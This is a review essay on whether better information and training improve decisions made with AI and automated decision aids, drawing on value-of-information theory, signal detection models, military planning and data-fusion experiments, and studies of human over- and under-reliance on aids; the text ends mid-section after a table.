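# Information quality, user training and the accuracy of decisions made with AI aids

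## How a decision aid can help, and how better information can fail to

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the final choice to that person. Examples include software that marks suspicious spots on a medical scan, a system that merges reports from many sensors into one map for a commander, and a chatbot that answers questions about a rash or a pension. People who build and buy such systems usually assume that better information leads to better decisions. Psychologists, engineers and physicians have tested that assumption for decades. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013), a conference paper from 1989 that went online in 2013, summarized the tests of its day and reported that some aids improved performance, others had little effect, and some lowered it. Newer experiments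 with far more capable aids have had similarly mixed results. Two common explanations for the failures are that users lack training and that the interface presents the information badly.

### From sensor reading to choice

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes Vista, a family of programs for the flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters from NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. One version went into service there in 1993. In each of the Shuttle's two large maneuvering engines, helium pressurized a fuel tank and an oxidizer tank, and when valves opened, the contents mixed and burned. If something went wrong during a critical burn, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to continue the burn, halt it or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, while halting too early could force it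 to ditch in the ocean.

The engineer worked from telemetry on temperatures, pressures, voltages and changes in velocity. No single reading was enough to establish what was wrong, because sensors fail as well as engines. If a tank's pressure reading rose when the true pressure could only fall, for example, an experienced engineer would suspect the sensor. Vista's designers put this kind of knowledge into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The program used the network to calculate the probability of each possible fault from all the readings together. Once the probability of an anomaly passed a small threshold, the screen listed the likely faults in order, with their probabilities. The engineer, who made the final choice, also saw a list of possible actions ranked by expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted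 by its probability.

The middle step is data fusion, which combines data from several sensors or sources into one picture or estimate. The field's standard model, from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, has six levels: cleaning up the incoming signals, identifying objects, assessing the situation, assessing its threats, managing the process and serving the user. Gutiérrez, Rampérez and colleagues (2025), in *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality*, point out that fusion work does not always cover the last step, the decision. Someone who receives an excellent fused estimate can still misread it, distrust it or lack the time to use it.

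### Four kinds of better information

Gutiérrez and colleagues define information quality as the fitness of information for a particular purpose. In practice, researchers break it down into accuracy, completeness, timeliness and relevance, and choose which of these to measure in each study. In studies of "better information", they have varied at least four things, which place quite different demands on the user.

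Aid reliability is the share of cases in which the aid's advice is correct. A more reliable aid would put the true fault at the top of the engineer's list more often, and the engineer can benefit just by following the list. More relevant facts, such as a record of how the tank pressure has moved over the past few minutes, don't identify the fault, so the engineer has to work out what they imply. Fresher data matter most where delay is harmful, and they are of little use to somebody who is still reading the previous screen. A statement of how reliable the data are contains no new information about the engine, so it can help only by changing how much weight the engineer gives to everything else on display. Such statements are one form of transparency, which means showing the user the aid's reasons, confidence, inputs or accuracy.

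An experiment on one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Why free information should never hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published a mathematical argument for the optimistic assumption in 1967, though Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all reached versions of it earlier (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Good imagined a person who can either choose among several acts now or first make an observation without reducing the payoff of any act. He proved that observing first never lowers the expected payoff, and raises it whenever some possible result would change the choice.

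A bet with payoffs from Whitmeyer (2023), *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, illustrates the reason. An action pays 20 if some condition holds and loses 30 if it does not, while doing nothing pays 0. The condition has a 50% chance of holding, so the action's expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and a sensible person declines. If a free test reveals whether the condition holds, the person acts only when it does, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5 × 20 = 10. If the test were worthless, they could ignore it and still get 0.

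In general, let f(j, k) be the payoff of act j when the observation has result k, weighted by the probability of that result. Without the observation, the person must choose the same act for every result, so the highest expected payoff is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). With it, the person can choose the best act for each result and expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k), which is always at least as large.

While Good compared one source of information with none, David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compared two sources with each other. It used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if, in any decision, a person could achieve with it whatever they could achieve with the other. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second source by adding noise to the first. For example, a blurred copy of a scan is never more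 useful than the original, at least to someone who reads both correctly.

Blackwell's standard requires much more than a higher reliability score. If one patient in a hundred has a tumor, an aid that always reports "no tumor" is 99% reliable but provides no information. An aid with fewer errors overall may also miss more of the dangerous cases, so a user who is especially worried about misses can reasonably prefer the less reliable aid.

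### What the proof takes for granted

Good's result applies to an idealized user. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the conditions: the observation costs nothing, making it does not change the thing observed, and the person will revise their probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms illustrates a violation of the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. Users of decision aids also break these conditions.

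The most obvious problem with extra information is the time it takes to read. Vista already had all the telemetry and could easily display more of it, but reading it would delay an engineer's decision and could confuse them. Horvitz and Barry therefore proposed calculating the net value of displaying extra data as the expected utility of the decision the engineer would make with it, after the delay of reading it, minus the expected utility of the decision they would make sooner without it. When the net value is negative, the display should leave the data out.

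Lehner and colleagues use invented figures to show how much lost time could reduce accuracy. In their example, a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and the aid is right 70% of the time. The person accepts half of the aid's recommendations, with no ability to tell good from bad. Considering a recommendation takes time, so after rejecting one, the person is right only 40% of the time. Together they score 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, below either one alone. Without the drop to 40%, they would score 65%, which is better than the person alone but still worse than the aid.

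The proof also requires the user to weigh evidence correctly. In the bet above, acting is worthwhile only when the probability of the condition exceeds 60%. Suppose a weak signal should raise that probability from 50% to about 56%. A user who overreacts and raises it to 62.5% will take the bet and lose almost 2 on average. Without the signal, they would have declined it and lost nothing.

Underreaction does subtler harm. Take a person who always moves half as far from 50% as the evidence warrants. A crude test has one result that rules a condition out and another that should raise its probability to 75%. On the second result this person reaches 62.5%, which is enough to act, and their expected payoff is 5. A finer test splits that second result into a weak one, which warrants 62.5%, and a strong one, which warrants 87.5%. A correct reasoner would act on both, and their expected payoff would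 still be 5. The underreactor reaches only 56% on the weak result and doesn't act, so their expected payoff falls to about 4.6, even though the finer test is more informative in Blackwell's sense. An underreactor of this sort never does worse than with no information at all, so the loss appears only when a finer source replaces a cruder one. Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that distort the correct probabilities in a fixed way, only Bayes's rule itself, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

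Two further conditions are easy to overlook. Good's proof assumes that the user's other evidence stays the same, but a person who looks less carefully once an aid is present replaces some of their own evidence with the aid's. The user must also know how far the sources overlap. A physician and an aid that examine the same scan share some of their evidence, and a physician who treats the two opinions as independent counts the shared evidence twice, an error known as correlation neglect.

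Finally, the user has to be free to disregard what they learn. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can harm people who must act on it, if they work with a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee also fails in games against opponents where a player's actions change the probabilities of the states they are betting on.

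### A worked example

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines tell two kinds of case apart, can be used to calculate exactly how much wrong weights reduce accuracy when everything else is in order. In this model, each case, say a scan with or without a tumor, produces a single number for the strength of the evidence. Tumor cases give higher numbers on average, but noise makes the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations of the noise. If both kinds of case are equally common and the cut-off lies halfway between the averages, the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is 50%, the same as guessing, when d′ is 0, and 69.1% when d′ is 1.

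An aid with independent noise may pass on the strength of its evidence as well as a yes or no. The user can then combine the aid's number with their own. If they add the two, the averages of the two groups lie d′(person) + d′(aid) apart, and the noise of the sum has a standard deviation of √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore the sum of the two d′ values divided by √2. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, use this equal-weighting rule as one of several yardsticks for human performance. The ideal rule weights each number in proportion to its source's d′, and the pair's sensitivity is then the square root of the sum of the squared d′ values. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give this formula for the best possible combination.

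For a person who is right 69.1% of the time alone, the two rules give these results:

| Aid's d′ | Aid alone | Pair, ideal weights | Pair, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.0% | 69.9% | 67.7% |
| 0.41 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

When the aid and the person are equally good, weighting them equally is ideal. With the d′ = 2 aid, a user who does this falls a little over one percentage point short of the ideal but still beats the aid. With the d′ = 3 aid, the user's accuracy rises to 92.1%, but the gap to the ideal grows to more than two points, and the pair does worse than the aid would alone. This happens once the aid's d′ exceeds about 2.4 times the person's. The user keeps weighting the two equally, which loses more accuracy as the aid improves.

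The table overstates how much most real aids can help, because many give only an alarm or no alarm. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person with d′ = 1 and a yes-or-no aid with d′ = 2 can reach a combined d′ of 2.06 at best, compared with 2.24 if the aid passed on its full evidence. The person then adds so little that modest distrust of the aid is enough to make the pair perform worse than the aid alone. With a weak aid, too much trust makes the pair perform worse than the person alone.

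### Fall, no change and shortfall

The table shows all three outcomes that studies of better information report. With equal weights, accuracy falls from 69.1% to 67.7% with the d′ = 0.3 aid, does not change with the d′ = 0.41 aid, and rises by less than it could with the two strongest aids.

These outcomes rest on different comparisons. A fall or lack of change is relative to how the same or similar people perform with poorer information or none. A shortfall is relative to an ideal, or sometimes to the aid working alone. Researchers testing the d′ = 3 aid could truthfully report in one experiment that the aid raised accuracy by 23 points, and in another that adding a human to the aid made it less accurate. A reader who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the aid had harmed the user's decisions. The efficiency of aid use, meaning how close the aided person comes to the best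 result possible from their own evidence and the aid's, measures only shortfall. As a ratio of d′ values, it drops from 95% with the d′ = 2 aid to 89% with the d′ = 3 aid, even though the aided person's accuracy rises.

For single decisions, researchers use "over-reliance" to mean following the aid when it is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting or discounting it when it is right. Earlier automation researchers called roughly the same tendencies "misuse" and "disuse". In the worked example, weighting the aids equally amounts to over-relying on the weakest and under-relying on the strongest, so one habit can produce both errors.

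Over-reliance is harder to measure than to define. The simplest method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experimental studies and note that the person might have made the same mistake unaided. To find out, an experimenter has to record the person's answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies did so in at least some of their experiments. However, people who must answer first may treat the advice differently from people who see it at once.

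### When is missing training to blame?

Users of an aid can receive two kinds of training, each through instruction or practice. Task training covers the job itself, such as reading scans. Aid training covers how a particular aid behaves, where it fails and when to rely on it.

The case for training people to use aids starts from Lehner and colleagues' example of a person and aid who together scored 55%. If the person learns to tell good advice from bad well enough to accept 70% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, the pair's score rises to 66%. That is better than the person alone but below the 70% they would get by always following the aid. Self-knowledge helps more in this calculation. A person who can predict 70% of the time whether their own answer will be right, and who turns to the aid only when they expect to be wrong, reaches 74%, provided the prediction takes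 no time.

A shortfall in accuracy does not necessarily mean that such training was missing. In the worked example, a user with a d′ of 1 who gives equal weight to the d′ = 3 aid scores 92.1%. Aid training that corrected the weights would raise the pair's score to 94.3%, and so would an interface that did the weighting automatically, without any training. Task training that raised the user's own d′ to 1.5 would raise the score to 94.4%, even if the weights stayed equal. Because these remedies for three different deficiencies lead to almost the same score, we cannot tell from the original 92.1% which deficiency was responsible.

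Comparing experts with novices does not by itself show that training improves decisions. Experts also differ from novices in confidence, motivation and the consequences they face for mistakes, and people who stay in a profession are not a random sample of those who entered it. To isolate the effect of training, an experimenter has to randomly assign similar people to receive it or not, then give everyone the same aid and the same cases. Training in the task and training in the use of the aid need separate groups so that their effects can be distinguished. To test whether better information helps only trained users, the experiment also has to vary the quality of the information and check whether the improvement is larger in the trained groups.

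Few studies have a similar design. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. The researchers who recorded expertise mostly relied on participants to rate their own.

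## Command and ship-routing exercises with more information and fused displays

Around 1980 the US armed forces were considering source data automation, which meant entering information into a computer where it originated instead of relaying it by hand. Advocates expected this to make information fresher, more accurate and more complete, and so to improve decisions. Lands (1980), in *Effects of information quality on decision making*, assumed that the information would improve and tested whether decisions would too.

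### Planning an embassy evacuation

Lands gave 30 military officers a fictional crisis in Botswana. Rebels were threatening the government, and the US embassy had asked for evacuation. Each officer worked alone and had to plan how to get the embassy's people out of the capital, Gaborone. All had maps, an intelligence summary and a nine-month-old evacuation plan.

Lands defined information quality by the age, currency, accuracy and completeness of the data. Age was how long news of an event took to reach the database, and currency was the time between the last update and a query. But the packets for the two randomly chosen groups of 15 differed in only a few facts. Officers in the well-informed group knew where an aircraft carrier was, that Gaborone's airport and the border were closed, and that no other airport was available. The other group did not have the carrier's precise position, was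 unsure about the border and had no information about any airport.

Each officer ranked three courses of action, and Lands scored the top two. The score for each was a risk factor, higher for safer plans, multiplied by 20 minus the evacuation time. The first choice counted for 70% of the officer's total and the second for 30%. The risk factor was 1 for lifting people straight out of the embassy by helicopter, 0.4 for flying them to the airport under guard and then on by plane, and 0 for driving them to the airport unprotected. One officer ranked the guarded airport route first and the direct helicopter lift second, with a time of 6 for each, and so scored 0.4 × 14 × 0.7 + 1 × 14 × 0.3 = 8.12.

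The well-informed group averaged 10.75 and the other group 5.73, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. Better information clearly led to better decisions here, without any training in the use of an aid. But the scoring favored officers who knew the airport was closed. An officer without that news could reason well and still score badly by routing everyone through it. The gap therefore reflects the value of the missing facts more than how well the officers weighed evidence. Luck also affected the scores. One officer read two paragraphs, said he was a helicopter man and would use helicopters whatever the situation, and so chose the method with the highest score.

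The poorly informed officers were as confident in their plans as the well-informed ones. Lands also compared scores with military rank, as a stand-in for experience. The correlation was 0.46 in the well-informed group and 0.36 in the other, and only the first passed a lenient test of significance. Lands inferred that experience had helped the officers with good information but could not make up for poor information. With 15 officers in each group, however, the two correlations are statistically indistinguishable, so they do not establish that better information and expertise reinforce each other.

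### More reports about the same target

Commanders often have to combine a stream of reports that are partly wrong, which is harder than changing a plan after reading that an airport has closed. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, with partners at two universities and a company, simulated this task in a computer game and published the results in 2016.

Players moved four units around a map of 14 by 14 squares to capture hidden targets. A new target appeared every 15 seconds and stayed where it was. Text reports gave its location, but each report had a 50% chance of being wrong, and a wrong one was always off by one square horizontally or vertically. If the first report puts a target at C7, there is a 50% chance that the target is there and, if the four possible errors are equally likely, a 12.5% chance that it is in each neighboring square. A second report of C7 raises the probability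 for that square to 80%. If the second report says C9 instead, the target must be at C8, the only square next to both.

The 24 players, all civilian employees of the laboratory, worked through a tutorial that explained these odds with diagrams, and then practiced on six targets. In separate test rounds, they received one, five or nine reports per target. All the reports were relevant, and earlier ones stayed on the screen, so players did not have to memorize them.

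Extra reports did not help players capture targets faster. Players took an average of 19.1 seconds with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment did not measure accuracy separately, because players could keep searching until they found the target, and a wrong guess only added to their time.

The researchers also wrote a program that received the same reports at the same times and always calculated the most likely square. It captured targets much faster with five reports than with one, but nine reports helped it little more than five. The extra reports were therefore useful, but the players missed the benefit. Their times were much the same as if they had acted on the first report and ignored the rest. The researchers attributed this to limits on how much information people can combine while doing several tasks under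 time pressure, and they expected that a simpler, unhurried task could show steady gains. The sample of 24 was too small to rule out a modest benefit or loss from the extra reports.

Performance fell outright in a task about winter roads. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn asked volunteers to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads, given a forecast of the overnight temperature. Some volunteers also received a temperature range or the probability of freezing, while others could request any or all of these extras. The volunteers who could choose did worse than those who received a fixed selection. Many of those who could choose requested fewer kinds of information as they learned which were useful, so practice may have removed part of the problem.

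### False labels and shared screens

In the Army laboratory's second experiment, 28 pairs of students played the target game. One student in each pair, the intelligence officer, read the reports and marked likely locations on the map, and the other, the operations officer, moved the units. The reports now came from two sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each pair played one round with these figures shown correctly on the screen, one with the figures swapped and one with no figures shown.

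Average capture times were 11.2 seconds with correct labels, 13.2 seconds with no labels and 17.0 seconds with swapped labels. Swapped labels made players reliably slower than correct labels or none, but the difference between correct labels and none could have been due to chance. A player who believed the swapped labels favored the source that was wrong 90% of the time.

The researchers also varied, between pairs, whether partners could see each other's information. Sharing made no reliable difference to capture times, but it lowered players' ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) from 3.32 to 3.04 and of their trust in their partner from 3.76 to 3.42, both on four-point scales. The researchers acknowledged that players who saw more might have lost confidence in their understanding without understanding less. Sharing also gave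 each player more to read without giving the pair any new facts, so it is a weak test of whether better information helps a team.

Some operations officers used the shared reports to act before their partner had marked a target. Pairs took longer to capture targets when the timing between partners varied widely within a round. The researchers suggested that doing both jobs helped with some targets and overloaded the player on others. The link between varied timing and slower capture is only a correlation, however, and the timing may have become erratic because the pair was already struggling.

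### Choosing a route for a ship

In more developed aids, the computer combines much of the information and the user chooses among the results. In *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems*, Uziel (2020) tested this arrangement at the Naval Postgraduate School in California with the Tool for Multi-objective Planning and Asset Routing. The tool uses data on weather, sea depth, hazards and the ship itself to suggest routes. Each route is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route is better on one measure, such as fuel, without being worse on another, such as distance.

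The basic version had no added AI, just a simple map and a table of figures for each route. A simplified AI version simulated the weather's effects and added one chart showing the probability of different levels of fuel use or bad weather. The information-dense AI version had all of this plus a plot of every route's fuel use against its distance.

Forty students at the school took part, 34 of them from the Marine Corps or the Navy. Uziel assigned them to versions in the order they arrived. Each received a manual by email, a spoken briefing, a guided tour of the screen and a quick-start sheet, then practiced on five scenarios and could ask questions. They then chose routes in 60 more scenarios while a camera tracked their eyes. Pupils widen when people work harder mentally, so Uziel used pupil diameter to measure mental load.

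| Version (Uziel) | Time per decision | Pupil diameter | Confidence, out of 7 | Share of gaze on the table of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no added AI | 30.2 s | 3.45 mm | 5.97 | 78% |
| Simplified AI | 25.8 s | 3.22 mm | 5.79 | 68% |
| Information-dense AI | 39.4 s | 3.61 mm | 5.92 | 50% |

Users of the simplified AI version decided significantly faster than users of the information-dense one, but not significantly faster than users of the basic version. Uziel nevertheless wrote that AI could significantly shorten decisions compared with a baseline tool. Confidence did not differ reliably between the versions. Users of all three relied mainly on the table of figures and almost never clicked on the probability chart.

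The volume of information may not explain the whole delay. Users of the dense version had to click on routes in the extra plot before the figures appeared in the table, so some of their extra time went on these required clicks. Users of the simplified version also rated themselves more experienced in planning sea routes than the other two groups did. Uziel discounted this difference because the analysis did not cover whether routes were correct, but experience can also make people faster.

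The pupil measurements are weaker evidence than their statistics suggest. Uziel analyzed more than 100,000 readings as if they were independent, but they came from at most 40 people, whose pupils differ in size to begin with. Screen brightness also affects pupil size, and the three screens looked different.

The main limitation is that Uziel had no practical way to score the routes. The experiment measured time and mental load, so it cannot show that accuracy fell with the dense display or rose with the simple one. Uziel proposed that the tool offer only routes with fuel use close to the average by default, because participants took 24.7 seconds with this short list and 38.8 seconds with the full range. Whether that would improve decisions depends on how often the short list leaves out the best route, which nobody measured.

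### Remembering what a fused display showed

People may need information that is no longer on the screen, for instance when a display fails or after an interruption. Waldron, Patrick and colleagues (2008), in *Designing information fusion for the encoding of visual-spatial information*, suspected that data fusion makes these situations harder to handle. If a computer merges the sources and keeps the answer displayed, the user has little reason to work it out or remember it.

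Participants flew simulated missions and estimated the positions of one, two or three fixed sites on a map 70 nautical miles square. The aircraft's radar gave the direction of a site but not its distance. A second aircraft flew 10 miles to one side, and a site lay roughly where the two aircraft's lines of direction crossed. In the unfused display, these lines appeared for two seconds out of every ten, and the pilot had to distinguish the crossings that marked sites from accidental ones. In the fused display, the computer marked each site's estimated position with a small square that stayed on the screen.

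In the first experiment, six pilots, each with at least ten years' experience, flew missions in a realistic jet simulator. During flight, they located two or three sites more accurately with the fused display, but accuracy for a single site was about the same across displays. Five minutes after each mission, the pilots marked the sites from memory on a paper map. The fused display no longer had an advantage, because accuracy had dropped significantly after fused missions and had hardly changed after unfused ones.

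The second experiment repeated the comparison with 42 students and a simpler simulation in which both displays used the same estimates. At the last prompt in flight, the average error was 2.79 with the fused display and 4.60 without it. After the delay, the two displays were again equal, but this time the students forgot some of what they had learned from both.

Waldron and colleagues describe this as poor retention of fused information. Fusion did not harm memory in absolute terms, because users of the fused display did better at first and equally well later. Fusion therefore helps a crew that needs the positions only in flight and, on average, leaves a crew that has to recall them five minutes later no worse off.

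A third experiment tested a remedy that required no instruction. All 79 students in the analysis used the fused display. Some saw its estimates continuously, some for eight seconds in every ten, and some for only two seconds in every ten, either in one stretch or as two separate seconds. A minute and a half after the mission, both two-second groups remembered the sites better than the group that saw the estimates continuously. Splitting the two seconds made no difference, which counts against the idea that the flashing itself caught people's attention. The results fit the researchers' view that people remember more when they have to hold a location in mind while the screen is blank.

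The group that saw estimates for eight seconds in every ten was also more accurate during flight than the group that saw them continuously. The continuous group did worse despite having strictly more access to the same fused information, which could not happen to the ideal reasoner in Good's proof. Waldron and colleagues had not predicted this result. They suggested that brief gaps led users to question estimates that were never fully accurate and to draw their own inferences. The two groups with the longest gaps did no better or worse in flight than the continuous group, so the finding needs repeating.

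### Two cameras against one

Gutiérrez and colleagues write that, under uncertainty, higher-quality information means a better chance of making the right decision. But researchers commonly judge image quality by features such as contrast, color, brightness and distortion. In *The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery*, Fox and Houpt (2016) point out that scores based on the image alone do not always predict how well people perform with it, and they tested people directly.

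Ten observers looked at photographs of a person for a quarter of a second. In one task they judged whether the person was pointing left or right, and in another whether the person was facing left or right. One camera recorded visible light and the other recorded heat. Observers saw a single camera's image, both images side by side, or a composite in which software had merged the two. On average, they were slower and less accurate with information from both cameras than from one. In the facing task, they were slower and less accurate with the composite than with the side-by-side images. In the pointing task, they were faster with the composite but slightly less accurate.

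Among the experiments in this section that had a right answer, this one comes closest to showing that a data-fused aid can lower accuracy. It doesn't clearly show that better information does harm, though, because merging two images discards part of each, and the composite can be less informative than either original. The side-by-side display discards nothing, but the two cameras showed largely the same thing, and Fox and Houpt limit their conclusion to such redundant images. In the field, a second camera is most useful when the first fails, as an ordinary camera does when a person is hidden behind a bush. Observers did better with visible light when judging pointing and with heat when judging facing, so the better camera also depended on the task.

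Fox and Houpt tested how well observers used two images by comparing their speed with a prediction based on their speed with each image alone. The prediction assumes that the observer processes both images at once, independently and at full speed, and answers as soon as either is enough. Suppose an observer has answered half the trials after half a second with each image alone. With both images, the predicted share of unanswered trials at that point is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the actual share is 40%, the ratio of actual to predicted processing is ln 0.4 / ln 0.25, or about 0.66. Fox and Houpt call this ratio the capacity coefficient, and a value of 1 means that neither image slows the processing of the other. Observers scored below 1 with both displays, and lower with the composite than with the other display.

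In a second experiment, observers practiced with the side-by-side images over several days and became faster and more accurate. Their capacity limitation did not change, meaning that they used the two images together no more efficiently than before. Further analysis ruled out that they were inspecting the images one after the other, and Fox and Houpt thought limits on attention were a more likely cause. However, the observers received no feedback after each answer, and an instructor who told them which camera to use for which task might have helped them more than repetition did.

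### Training as a possible explanation

None of these researchers found that better information in a fused aid reduced accuracy because users lacked training. They also didn't give trained and untrained people the same fused aid at several levels of quality. In the target game and the ship-routing study, everyone received the same kind of preparation. The Army researchers listed training and experience among the real-world factors that their experiments left out.

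A lack of training could still have contributed to the results. Players who gained nothing from nine reports might have done better after a week of drills to spot that C7 and C9 together imply C8. But the researchers' program already made that inference, and a display that highlighted the program's best guess might have helped untrained players just as much. The experiment did not compare either the drills or the display with the original game.

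Waldron and colleagues studied students and pilots, which allows a rough comparison of inexperienced and experienced users. Students had particular trouble locating three sites without fusion. Pilots coped better, perhaps because they were used to telling real crossings from accidental ones. The fused display's advantage had disappeared in both groups by the time of the memory test. Experience does not seem to have prevented this loss among the pilots, though there were only six of them and they used a different simulator.

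Uncertainty about the human contribution also affects purchasing decisions. In *Modeling the Operational Value of Data Fusion on ASW and Other Missions*, Miller, Blais and Green (2020) studied how the US Navy could estimate the value of Minotaur, a system that merges data from the sensors of patrol planes and helicopters into one shared picture. They reported that its effect on missions was unclear because the Navy's simulations did not readily capture how better fusion affects a crew's understanding. The quickest solution, they advised, was to represent fusion as a "super" sensor that detects and identifies ships at long range with high probability. This approach would in effect assume that crews make full use of the improved picture, but players in the target game failed to make full use of their extra reports. Miller and colleagues suggested comparing the simulated results with those of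 real exercises. Their sponsor also tried to get them access to the aircraft simulators, but none was available.

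## Detection tasks with aids of rising reliability

In a detection task, a person sorts a long series of cases into two kinds, which is much simpler than planning an evacuation or routing a ship. The experimenter knows the right answer to each case, sets the aid's reliability and can calculate the best score that the person and the aid could reach together. Researchers can therefore improve the aid in steps and measure how much of the improvement carries over to the final decisions.

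### Sorting blue from orange

In three experiments from 2017, Bartlett and McCarley asked 113 people at Flinders University in Australia to imagine they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into a blue strain and an orange one. Each sample was a square image of tiny blue and orange dots, and each dot had a 52% chance of being the color of the sample's strain.

On each aided trial, the aid's verdict appeared for one second. The image followed and stayed until the participant pressed a key for blue or orange. The participant then learned whether the answer was right. To produce the verdict, a program drew a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1.5 for orange samples or −1.5 for blue ones. It reported orange if the number was above zero and blue if it was below. This gave the aid a d′ of 3 and made it right 93% of the time. Participants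 knew the 93% figure. In two of the experiments, the screen also showed the size of the number as a rating of the aid's evidence, as in "Orange 2.14".

After practicing with and without the aid, each participant sorted 100 samples alone and 100 with it. Participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by always following the aid, and about 95% by optimally combining its advice with their own judgment.

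To find out what people were doing instead, Bartlett and McCarley used each person's unaided d′ and the aid's d′ to calculate the sensitivity that each of seven strategies would produce. They then subtracted the person's actual aided sensitivity from each prediction.

| Strategy | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|
| Average the two sets of evidence, with ideal weights | 1.00 |
| Average the two sets of evidence, with equal weights | 0.92 |
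| Demand stronger evidence to contradict the aid, by the ideal amount | 0.69 |
| Answer orange if either the person or the aid judges it orange | 0.46 |
| Always follow whichever of the two is better | 0.29 |
| In a disagreement, defer to the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| In a disagreement, flip a coin | −0.27 |

Deferring 93% of the time, known as probability matching, came closest, but participants contradicted the aid much more often than it implies. Two looser descriptions fitted their answers about equally well. In the first, each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements. In the second, people demand stronger evidence before contradicting the aid, but not as strong as they should. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this insufficient adjustment "sluggish". Bartlett and McCarley preferred the second description, because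 the first fitted only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly between never and always.

These participants adjusted too little to the aid's reports. When a 93% reliable aid reports orange, the odds on orange are about 13 to 1, so a person should answer blue only if their own view of the image favors blue by more than 13 to 1. The participants' cut-offs lay about halfway between this point and no adjustment at all. A typical participant therefore overruled the aid at odds of roughly 3.5 to 1, which would be right for an aid that is about 78% reliable.

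People who saw the aid's ratings did no better than people who saw only the color, and adding a points system to reward accuracy made no clear difference. With this aid, a rating of 2.14 means odds of about 600 to 1 that the verdict is right, while a rating of 0.2 means less than 2 to 1. People could have done well by following the aid when the rating was high and their own eyes when it was low. The instructions explained only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. A lack of training on the aid is therefore a plausible explanation, but so is the display, which could have shown a percentage. Bartlett and McCarley tested neither remedy, and suspected that participants had avoided the effort of remembering one more number.

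### Better aids, larger shortfalls

Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's sensitivity, and the 60% aid did not. However, people came close to the best performance possible with the 60% aid, but fell far short of what was possible with the 96% aid.

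*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis that McCarley supervised, points out that the ideal way to treat an aid that barely beats guessing is to ignore it almost completely. People who give every aid too little weight will therefore look efficient when the aid is poor, which does not mean that they have some special skill with poor aids.

In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) also varied the difficulty of the task. Their 127 participants performed a signal detection task with and without an aid, and different people faced different levels of reliability and difficulty. Aided performance always fell short of the ideal, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The aid deserves more weight in both situations, because its evidence is better in the first and the person's is worse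 in the second. The researchers concluded that people do not increase their dependence on the aid enough.

Although accuracy fell short, nothing in the result implies that a more reliable aid made people less accurate. In the comparison of the 60%, 85% and 96% aids, the more reliable ones clearly raised performance. Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as substantial, though their abstract gives no figure. The 2017 experiments give one measured example, a loss of about five percentage points (90% instead of 95%).

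The formulas in their supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, make it possible to work out how such losses grow. Suppose both kinds of case are equally common and the aid is right with probability r on each. A user who moves their cut-off by c standard deviations in the direction of the aid's verdict is right with probability

r × Φ(d′/2 + c) + (1 − r) × Φ(d′/2 − c),

where d′ is the user's own sensitivity. The first term covers the cases where the aid is right and the second those where it is wrong. The ideal shift is c = ln(r/(1 − r))/d′, so it grows as the aid improves and as the user's own sensitivity declines.

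A hypothetical user treats every aid as if it were right 70% of the time but otherwise decides optimally. Working alone, this user is right 69.1% of the time on a hard task (d′ = 1) and 84.1% of the time on an easier one (d′ = 2).

| Aid's reliability | Hard task, ideal use | Hard task, fixed trust | Easier task, ideal use | Easier task, fixed trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.5% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
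| 85% | 85.5% | 82.9% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| 96% | 96.0% | 88.9% | 96.6% | 91.5% |

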